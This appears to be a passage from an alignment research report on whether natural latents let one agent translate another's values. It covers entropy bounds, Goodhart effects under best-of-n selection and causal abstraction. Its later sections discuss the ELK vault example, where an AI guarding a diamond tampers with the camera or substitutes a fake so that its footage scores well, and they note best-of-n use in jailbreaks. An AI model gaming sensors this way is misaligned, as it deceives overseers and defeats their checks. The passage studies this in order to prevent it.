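The formula contains R, the gap between the best and worst cases, which can be much larger than what is usually at stake. Suppose a factory makes several types of pill, and two inspectors each write a report on every pill. Both reports record the pill's type and whether it contains a lethal contaminant, as one in a million does. Everything else in one report is unrelated to anything in the other.

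Alice's latent, which is the type together with whether the pill is contaminated, is an exact natural latent over the two reports. Bob's latent is the type alone. Each report determines it, and the only dependence it leaves unexplained is that the reports always agree about the contaminant. A yes-or-no variable that is true one time in a million has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits. If the tolerance is 0.001 bits, Bob's latent is well within it, and would still be within it if it left out 46 unrelated distinctions of the same rarity (own arithmetic). The theorem's guarantee also holds, since Bob's uncertainty about Alice's latent is only 0.00002 bits.

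Suppose Alice loses 1 unit from an ordinary mistake, such as putting a pill in the wrong box, and a million units when a patient takes a contaminated pill. If Bob judges pills by his latent, he treats the contaminated ones as sound, and his average loss is 1 unit per pill, the same as if he had put every pill in the wrong box. The table compares distinctions of different rarity, where the loss from missing a distinction rises in proportion to its rarity (own arithmetic).

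| How often the distinction matters | Bits lost by leaving it out | Cost each time | Average loss per case | Limit given by Rε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 10,000 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 1 million | 1 | 10.7 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000003 | 1 billion | 1 | 15.7 |

The formula is correct in every row, but when R is a million, Alice would need a tolerance of 0.00000002 bits to guarantee an average loss below a hundredth of a unit. That is 50,000 times stricter than 0.001. The weight entropy gives a distinction depends mainly on how often the distinction matters. Rare events get some extra weight, because a one-in-a-million event carries about 20 bits of surprise when it happens, but that extra weight grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. The weight a distinction has in Alice's values depends on what is at stake,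 which need not follow that logarithm.

Even if Bob knows how often pills are contaminated, he still can't tell which pill to throw away. He can take one unit off the value of every pill, but that only makes his total right over a long run.

Alice can fix the measure if she knows how much is at stake in each case (own arithmetic). She can weight each case by the largest loss that a mistake about it could cause. The weight is a million for a contaminated pill and 1 for a sound one, which she might discard by mistake. The average weight is about 2. When she rescales the weighted probabilities to sum to 1, half of the total falls on contaminated pills. Bob's type-only latent now leaves a full bit of uncertainty, which exceeds any sensible tolerance. A latent that leaves ε bits under the new weights has an expected loss of at most ε/2 times the average weight, so a tolerance of 0.001 bits would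 keep the expected loss to a thousandth of a unit per pill.

The earlier condition, that a latent must stay natural no matter how an agent mixes several distributions, would also exclude Bob's latent if one of those distributions were half contaminated pills and half sound ones. Both repairs depend on someone already knowing that contamination matters. With the new weights, Alice also needs to know that Bob's latents explain the dependence between the reports in the cases she fears most. His latents could explain nearly all of that dependence in ordinary use and still fail to explain it in those cases.

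### What the views do not record

Some things people value have little or no effect on what anyone can observe. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a smiling face that may really be a grimace. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a summary of the argument, says nobody can get data about some things, including a person's inner experience of happiness and the states of beings we don't know exist.

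The guarantee weakens quickly when behaviour reveals happiness imperfectly. Suppose that people are happy half the time, and that a person's face and voice each reveal whether they are happy with 90% accuracy. Each view then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the person is happy. The theorem limits Bob's uncertainty only to the sum, 0.94 bits, so his guesses could be wrong up to 47% of the time. If his latent were a copy of the face, he would be wrong only 10% of the time (own arithmetic). The evidence therefore supports a decent guess, but the theorem guarantees Alice little better than a coin toss. If no view gives any information about the experience, Bob can predict everything perfectly with a model that leaves it out.

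A particular individual is a different case. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) proposes working through the mathematics for a list of sample concepts, including Fido, an imaginary pet dog, as distinct from dogs in general. Fido may well be a natural latent over a small part of the world. Photographs of him from different days show the same markings, and his cells contain the same genome. A second agent that predicts those photographs or cells and explains what they have in common must therefore have a variable for what is distinctive about him.

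But most agents have no reason to pay attention to that part of the world. In a collection where one photograph in a million shows Fido, leaving him out loses the same 0.00002 bits as leaving out the contaminated pill, though to his owner he may be the most important thing in it. His owner may also care that he is the same dog who grew up in the house. If someone replaced him with a perfect double, the new photographs would match the old ones, and any variable computed from markings or genes would have the same value for both dogs.

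A translation with no error in bits may also fail to preserve a value. Suppose Alice hears creaking upstairs and downstairs on the same nights and believes that a restless ghost causes both. Her variable for whether the ghost is restless is redundant across the two floors. Bob explains the creaking by timbers that shrink on cold nights. By the theorem, his latents must determine Alice's variable, and they do, because the ghost is restless exactly when the night is cold. If Alice wants the ghost to be at peace, Bob can translate this without error into a preference for warm nights, but it's doubtful that Alice would accept warm nights as what she wanted. Her wish depended on what she believed caused the creaking, whereas the theorem matches her variable with the pattern it tracks in the observations.

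### Values that people can name

These cases may seem marginal because people have names for much of what they value and teach those names to one another. If people can learn "kindness" or "fairness" from a few examples, and different people learn from different examples, the concept can probably be inferred from many parts of experience, as redundancy requires.

Language also captures rare but important distinctions better than entropy does. People have the word "poisoned" even though very little of their food is poisoned, so vocabulary reflects what matters as well as what is common. An AI that learned from human writing would have encountered contaminated pills far more often there than it would in a factory. That is a good reason to expect it to have the concept, but the reason comes from what people chose to write about rather than from the theorem.

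However, a name does not show that everything a person means by it is redundant. People can name pain because it goes with wincing, crying and complaint, and these signs are all a second agent is sure to find. People also have similar bodies and senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any concept, one could design a system that observes the same world through different senses and never forms that concept. Even a person with sharply reduced senses would be unable to form many concepts that seem natural. This challenges the assumption that Alice and Bob have the same views. The theorem still applies where they do, but Alice can't assume that an AI with different instruments has the views over which her values are redundant.

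There is also little worked evidence for the concepts people use most in moral arguments. *A Test Suite for Concepts* notes that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, trees, coins and dogs as examples and very rarely considers friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, so its own list includes monogamy and consciousness. Readers suggested more concepts, and their discussion of honesty shows how hard such cases can be. One reader pointed out that an ant trap deceives ants into carrying home poison that seems to be food, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. The reader thought this might be because we don't communicate with ants as agents, and worried that a far more capable AI might see people the same way. Another distinguished leaking false information to an enemy spy from luring soldiers into a trap with a white flag, because both sides benefit from being able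 to surrender. A third argued that honesty has approval built into its meaning, so people hesitate to call a deception dishonest if they think it is justified.

If the third reader is right, Alice and Bob could agree on every fact about who misled whom and still disagree about which acts were dishonest. The facts may be redundant across many views, but how Alice separates honest acts from dishonest ones depends partly on her values, which she was hoping to translate.

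Critics of the wider natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind arrive at much the same concepts, raise similar doubts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, expects its concepts to be alien to ours "at least in the places which matter". If so, success with concepts like trees and temperatures would be little evidence of success with values. Charlie Steiner has the opposite worry, that there are too many natural abstractions. An AI might then find several candidates near what people mean by happiness, with nothing to single out the right one. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some candidates are more natural than others, because methods that can learn efficiently about our universe favour them more strongly.

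A reader of *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* objected that the most natural candidate need not be the one people want. On this reading, even if the defence is right, an AI would learn some other concept in place of the values we hoped to give it. The pill factory supports the objection. If two candidates for "happiness" differ in one case in a million, each determines the other to within 0.00002 bits, so a tolerance of 0.001 is too loose to distinguish them. The theorem guarantees that Bob has something close to what Alice means, but its measure of closeness doesn't include how much the remaining difference matters to her.

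*The AI is the model* suggests a different approach, in which the AI models the person's inner world as well as the outer one. The AI needs a concept of the gym because the gym appears in the person's plans and desires. In this report's terms, Alice's own statements become the views. If she often calls acts honest or dishonest, her standard may be redundant across her statements from different years, even though nothing in the acts themselves identifies it. An agent that predicts these statements and explains why they agree must then encode her standard, including the approval built into it.

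This route can capture only what Alice's words and deeds reveal. De Font-Reaulx notes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. For example, Alice may care about the happiness of a stranger whom none of her choices will ever affect. Even when her words reveal her standard, they show how she applies it to the world as she sees it. If she calls a skilled liar honest because he has fooled her, a Bob who learns only to predict her verdicts will call him honest too.

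## When an agent acts on the translated value

The bounds on Bob's mistakes and on Alice's losses assume a fixed joint distribution of the views and both agents' latents. This is reasonable if Bob only reports the value of Alice's latent Λ. If he acts to bring about the values of Λ she prefers, his actions change the distribution, and a translation that was almost always right can become wrong most of the time.

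### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose Bob considers N plans, whose outcomes are independent draws from the ordinary distribution. He uses his translation to estimate how much Alice would value each outcome, then carries out the plan with the highest estimate. Let p be the probability that he mistranslates an outcome drawn from this distribution. He can pick a mistranslated outcome only if at least one of the N is mistranslated, which happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. This is at most Np.

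When Alice's and Bob's predictions about the valley's pond differed slightly, the bound on his mistakes was 6%. With 17 plans, the simple bound Np is 102%, so it rules nothing out. The exact worst case is a 65% chance of a mistake, which rises above 99% at 75 plans. The expected-loss bound can also grow by a factor of N. For a thousand plans, the simple bound guarantees Alice at most a 1% chance of a mistake only if Bob's uncertainty about Λ is at most 0.00002 bits (own arithmetic).

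Engineers use the same procedure, called best-of-n sampling, to improve the output of language models. The model writes n answers, a reward function scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the probability of each answer y under this procedure. If F(y) is the probability that a single answer from the model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower, then best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. This is at most n times the probability of y in a single sample, F(y) − F⁻(y).

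They also prove that the KL divergence from the new distribution to the ordinary one is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For 17 plans, a shift of at most 2.7 bits can therefore raise a 6% error rate to 65% (own arithmetic).

The worst case requires every wrongly translated outcome to score higher than every correctly translated one. If the mistakes are unrelated to the scores, selection leaves the error rate at p, and if they tend to score badly, selection removes them. Alice should expect close to the worst case when real successes are rare. Suppose one plan in a thousand works, and one in a hundred fails but looks to Bob as if it works. His translation is right 99% of the time, but ten of every eleven plans that look good to him are failures, so the first promising plan he finds will fail 91% of the time (own arithmetic).

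Selection can also help at first and then do harm. Suppose the outcomes' true values to Alice follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but 1% of outcomes, worth 0 to her on average, look better to Bob than any real success. The table shows what happens as he considers more plans (own arithmetic).

| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan is a mistake | Average value to Alice |
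|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being good when people make it a target. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer procedure that favours high scores without always taking the highest. Taking the highest is better when the scores are accurate, but when they contain errors, for a given N some intermediate strength of selection best balances the gain in true reward against the errors.

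Not every error behaves like those in the table. If the true values and Bob's errors follow independent bell curves, and the curve for the errors is half as wide, 80% of the apparent gain from selection is real, however many plans he considers (own arithmetic). But a bound in bits limits how often Bob is wrong, not by how much, so Alice can't use it to determine which kind of error to expect. The worst case is likely when someone searches for mistakes on purpose. Beirami and colleagues note that people use best-of-n to jailbreak language models (get them to break their safety rules).

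### One distribution, two causal structures

Even an exact translation can lead to bad actions. Suppose a wheel stands in a channel that feeds a pond. One log records whether the wheel is turning, and the other records whether the pond is filling. On half of the days, water flows, the wheel turns and the pond fills. On the other days, none of these happens.

Alice thinks that a stream drives the wheel. Bob thinks that the wheel is a pump that lifts water into the channel. Each has a latent Λ for whether the water is flowing, and it is an exact natural latent over the two logs. In Alice's model Λ causes both views, Λ→X1 and Λ→X2. In Bob's the causes form a chain, X1→Λ→X2. The two structures can produce the same joint distribution because

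P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ) = P(X1) P(Λ|X1) P(X2|Λ)

by the ordinary rules of probability. Wentworth and Lorell take a joint distribution as given and use arrows only to express how it factorizes, so their theorem treats the two models as identical. Their own examples include both structures. A die's bias influences all of its rolls, whereas the conserved part of a changing system comes from the starting state and carries over into the final one.

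The models make different predictions when someone intervenes, that is, sets a variable from outside and lets everything else respond as usual. The table shows how often each event would then happen (own arithmetic).

| Intervention | Alice's model | Bob's model |
|---|---|---|
| turn the wheel | the pond fills on half of days | the pond always fills |
| stop the wheel | the pond fills on half of days | the pond never fills |
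| make water flow in the channel | the wheel always turns | the wheel turns on half of days |

If Alice wants the pond to fill, Bob will turn the wheel. He has translated her goal perfectly, but if she is right about the stream, turning the wheel won't help.

No amount of watching would settle this disagreement. Turning the wheel by hand on a single dry day would, so one could call it an ordinary disagreement about facts and not a failure of translation, but some experiments are too dangerous or expensive to try. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, point out that a statistical model normally implies one joint distribution, while a causal model implies a family of them, one for each intervention. The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on only one member of that family.

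The KL divergence between their two models is zero, so only a measure based on interventions can distinguish them. A reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had in mind a measure that resembles the structural intervention distance, which counts the ordered pairs of variables where setting the first affects the second differently in the two models. For the wheel, the water and the pond, the count is three out of six (own arithmetic). Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) object in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that this distance covers only interventions on one variable at a time and ignores the size of each difference.

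### Tampering with one view

Bob can also make the views disagree by changing one of them directly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

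Suppose a scale under the diamond provides a second view. On ordinary days, the picture shows a diamond exactly when the scale registers its weight, so Alice's latent, "the diamond is there", can be computed perfectly from either view. Then someone takes the diamond while the camera plays an old recording. The function that reads the picture gives "there", and the function that reads the scale gives "gone". The translation theorem gives no reason to prefer either function, because days like this have probability zero under the distribution it assumes.

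Christiano and colleagues reach the same difficulty by considering how to train a reporter, a part added to the predictor to answer questions about what is really happening. They would train it on simple scenes, where people can be sure of the answers. Two kinds of reporter fit these data. A direct translator computes the person's variable for where the diamond is from the predictor's own variables, such as what is at each position in space. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Training does not favour the honest one, because both give the same answers on every training scene, but they give opposite answers when the AI fools the camera.

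The predictor does contain the missing information. As Christiano and colleagues argue, if it forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because of a robber's tampering, the tampering must appear somewhere in its variables. So Bob's latents may well determine whether the diamond is there, even on that day, but the ordinary distribution doesn't single out the function that computes it.

Tampering is also the kind of case where selection does the most harm. Stopping a skilled thief may be hard, and few plans would then protect the diamond, but any plan that controls the camera can produce perfect footage. An AI that searches for the plan with the best predicted footage may therefore find tampering first.

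### What causal abstraction requires

In the vault, the correct translation is the one that keeps the diamond's causal role. The diamond affects both the picture and the scale, and changing the picture does not move the diamond. Researchers in causal abstraction study when a coarse causal model preserves such relations from a more detailed one.

Rubenstein and colleagues give the basic condition. Let τ map each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, and let ω do the same for interventions. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i, carrying out i in the detailed model and applying τ to the result gives the same distribution as carrying out ω(i) in the coarse model. For a gas, this means we can use temperature and pressure alone to predict the effect of heating and get the same answer as if we had followed every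 particle.

Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and trials of different diets gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the current consensus, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the risk, so raising total cholesterol has no consistent result.

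The mediation condition would often have revealed this problem, because two samples of a patient's blood share both levels and the total explains only part of what they share. But in a population where the two levels always rise and fall together, the total determines both, so apart from measurement error it is a natural latent over the samples. It stops being one when a diet changes only one of the levels (own check).

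The condition also depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compare a model in which X2 copies X1 with one in which the two are unrelated. If the only allowed interventions are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, each model is an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states more generally that when few interventions are allowed, the condition constrains fewer distributions and the two models are more weakly connected.

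Beckers and Halpern prevent this by deriving ω from τ. A detailed intervention counts as setting a coarse variable only if the states it leaves possible correspond exactly to that setting. In one of their examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the coarse model records only each group's total. Setting all the votes in a group sets its total, but fixing one voter's choice as "yes" leaves the total anywhere from 1 to 33. That second intervention has no coarse counterpart, so the coarse model doesn't have to predict its effect.

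Interfering with one view is often this kind of intervention. A model with a single temperature for the whole gas has no counterpart for heating one portion, and a model that records only whether the diamond is there has no counterpart for changing the camera's picture. A scientist who wants a usable theory of gases can reasonably exclude such interventions. If Alice excludes them, she loses the guarantee in cases where she needs it, because Bob can still carry them out.

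### Approximate causal abstraction

Beckers and colleagues allow the two ways of predicting an effect to give different results, and measure the distance between them. In their strictest version, the coarse model's error is the largest distance over all allowed interventions and circumstances. They also define versions that average the distance over circumstances, or that count only how often it is large.

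A coarse intervention can also have many detailed implementations. Someone could set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. People don't normally worry about this, because a heater with a fan spreads the warmth fairly evenly. So Beckers and colleagues also define an error that weights each implementation by how likely it is.

This average is suitable for a heater but not for an agent that chooses among implementations. If Bob compares N ways of warming the room and picks the best by his own score, he can make a rare, harmful method up to N times as likely (own arithmetic). Alice would need to know the error for the worst implementation, or have a reliable limit on how hard Bob searches.

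Recent papers make the choice of average explicit. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes perfect abstractions as rare and defines an error that combines results across environments as well as interventions. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) defines consistency for one question at a time, so a coarse model can be right about some effects and wrong about others. It also gives an algorithm for building a coarse model that is consistent on every question that can be asked in coarse terms. But two diets that raise total cholesterol by the same amount look the same in coarse terms, so such a model would not help a patient choose between them.

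*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) comes closer to addressing tampering. When it samples interventions to measure a coarse model's error, it includes a dummy variable that stands for interventions on details the coarse model leaves out. In the vault, the camera's wiring would be such a detail. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) considers a broad class of interventions, including those that fix a variable's value and those that change how it responds, as when someone adjusts a thermostat.

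Alice's variable may also not correspond to any single variable of Bob's. If he records what is at each position in space, moving the diamond out of the vault means changing many of his variables together. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives an exact account of such distributed interventions, in which setting one coarse variable corresponds to a coordinated change in the detailed model.

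### Natural latents that survive interventions

One repair is to require mediation and redundancy after every intervention Bob might make, just as the earlier condition required a latent to stay natural at all mixture weights. Suppose for each intervention, Alice and Bob agree on the resulting distribution of the views, the same functions f1(X1) and f2(X2) still give Alice's latent, and Bob's latents still mediate. Then the translation theorem applies after each intervention separately.

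By itself, this allows the function from Bob's latents to Alice's to change from one intervention to the next. In the exact case, a single function is enough if the intervention doesn't change how Bob's latents produce one of the views, say X2. For any given value of his latents, X2 then has the same distribution as before, so Alice's latent, f2(X2), has the same value as before (own arithmetic). But this works only for values of his latents that also occur in the ordinary distribution. If tampering with the camera gives his latents a new value, the ordinary distribution does not determine how to translate it, which is why the direct translator and the human simulator can differ.

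Taken literally, the repair is too strict, because it would exclude most of the variables the theory is meant to cover. If Bob can set X1 to any value a and X2 to any value b, redundancy requires f1(a) = f2(b) for every a and b, which only a constant satisfies (own arithmetic). Setting just one view is usually enough to break redundancy. If Alice is right about the wheel, turning it by hand on a dry day makes the two logs inconsistent about the water, so her latent fails. Temperature and the presence of the diamond fail in the same way, because both are common causes of the views.

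A more modest version requires redundancy only among the views that an intervention leaves untouched. The disagreement about the wheel then disappears, because Alice and Bob must agree on what the pond does after someone turns the wheel. The vault needs more sensors, such as a camera, a scale and a laser, so that if Bob tampers with any one of them, the other two still agree. The theorem applies to the two remaining sensors if Bob's latents explain the dependence between them. If Alice doesn't know which sensors he has changed, she can go by the majority, which is right as long as he controls at most k of 2k+1 sensors (own arithmetic).

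Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but are unwilling to rely on them. The approach may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they think it is dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

The repair also needs much more agreement than the original theorem. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which an agent can leave alone, set to yes or set to no, there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) possible interventions, too many for Alice and Bob to test. They could share a causal theory that predicts most of the effects, but then the guarantee would depend on how accurate that theory is. Alice would also not want to try some of the interventions that matter most, such as a successful theft.

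More sensors don't help if Bob can control all of them. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its diamond example, considers two worlds with identical observations. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. One proposal it discusses is to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening, since a human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds. In terms of natural latents, the variable "the sensors show a diamond" can meet both conditions perfectly in the second world, because the sensors agree with one another and Bob's latents explain why. To distinguish this variable from "the diamond is there", Alice needs evidence that Bob has not arranged. For example, she could open the vault and have a jeweller examine the stone.
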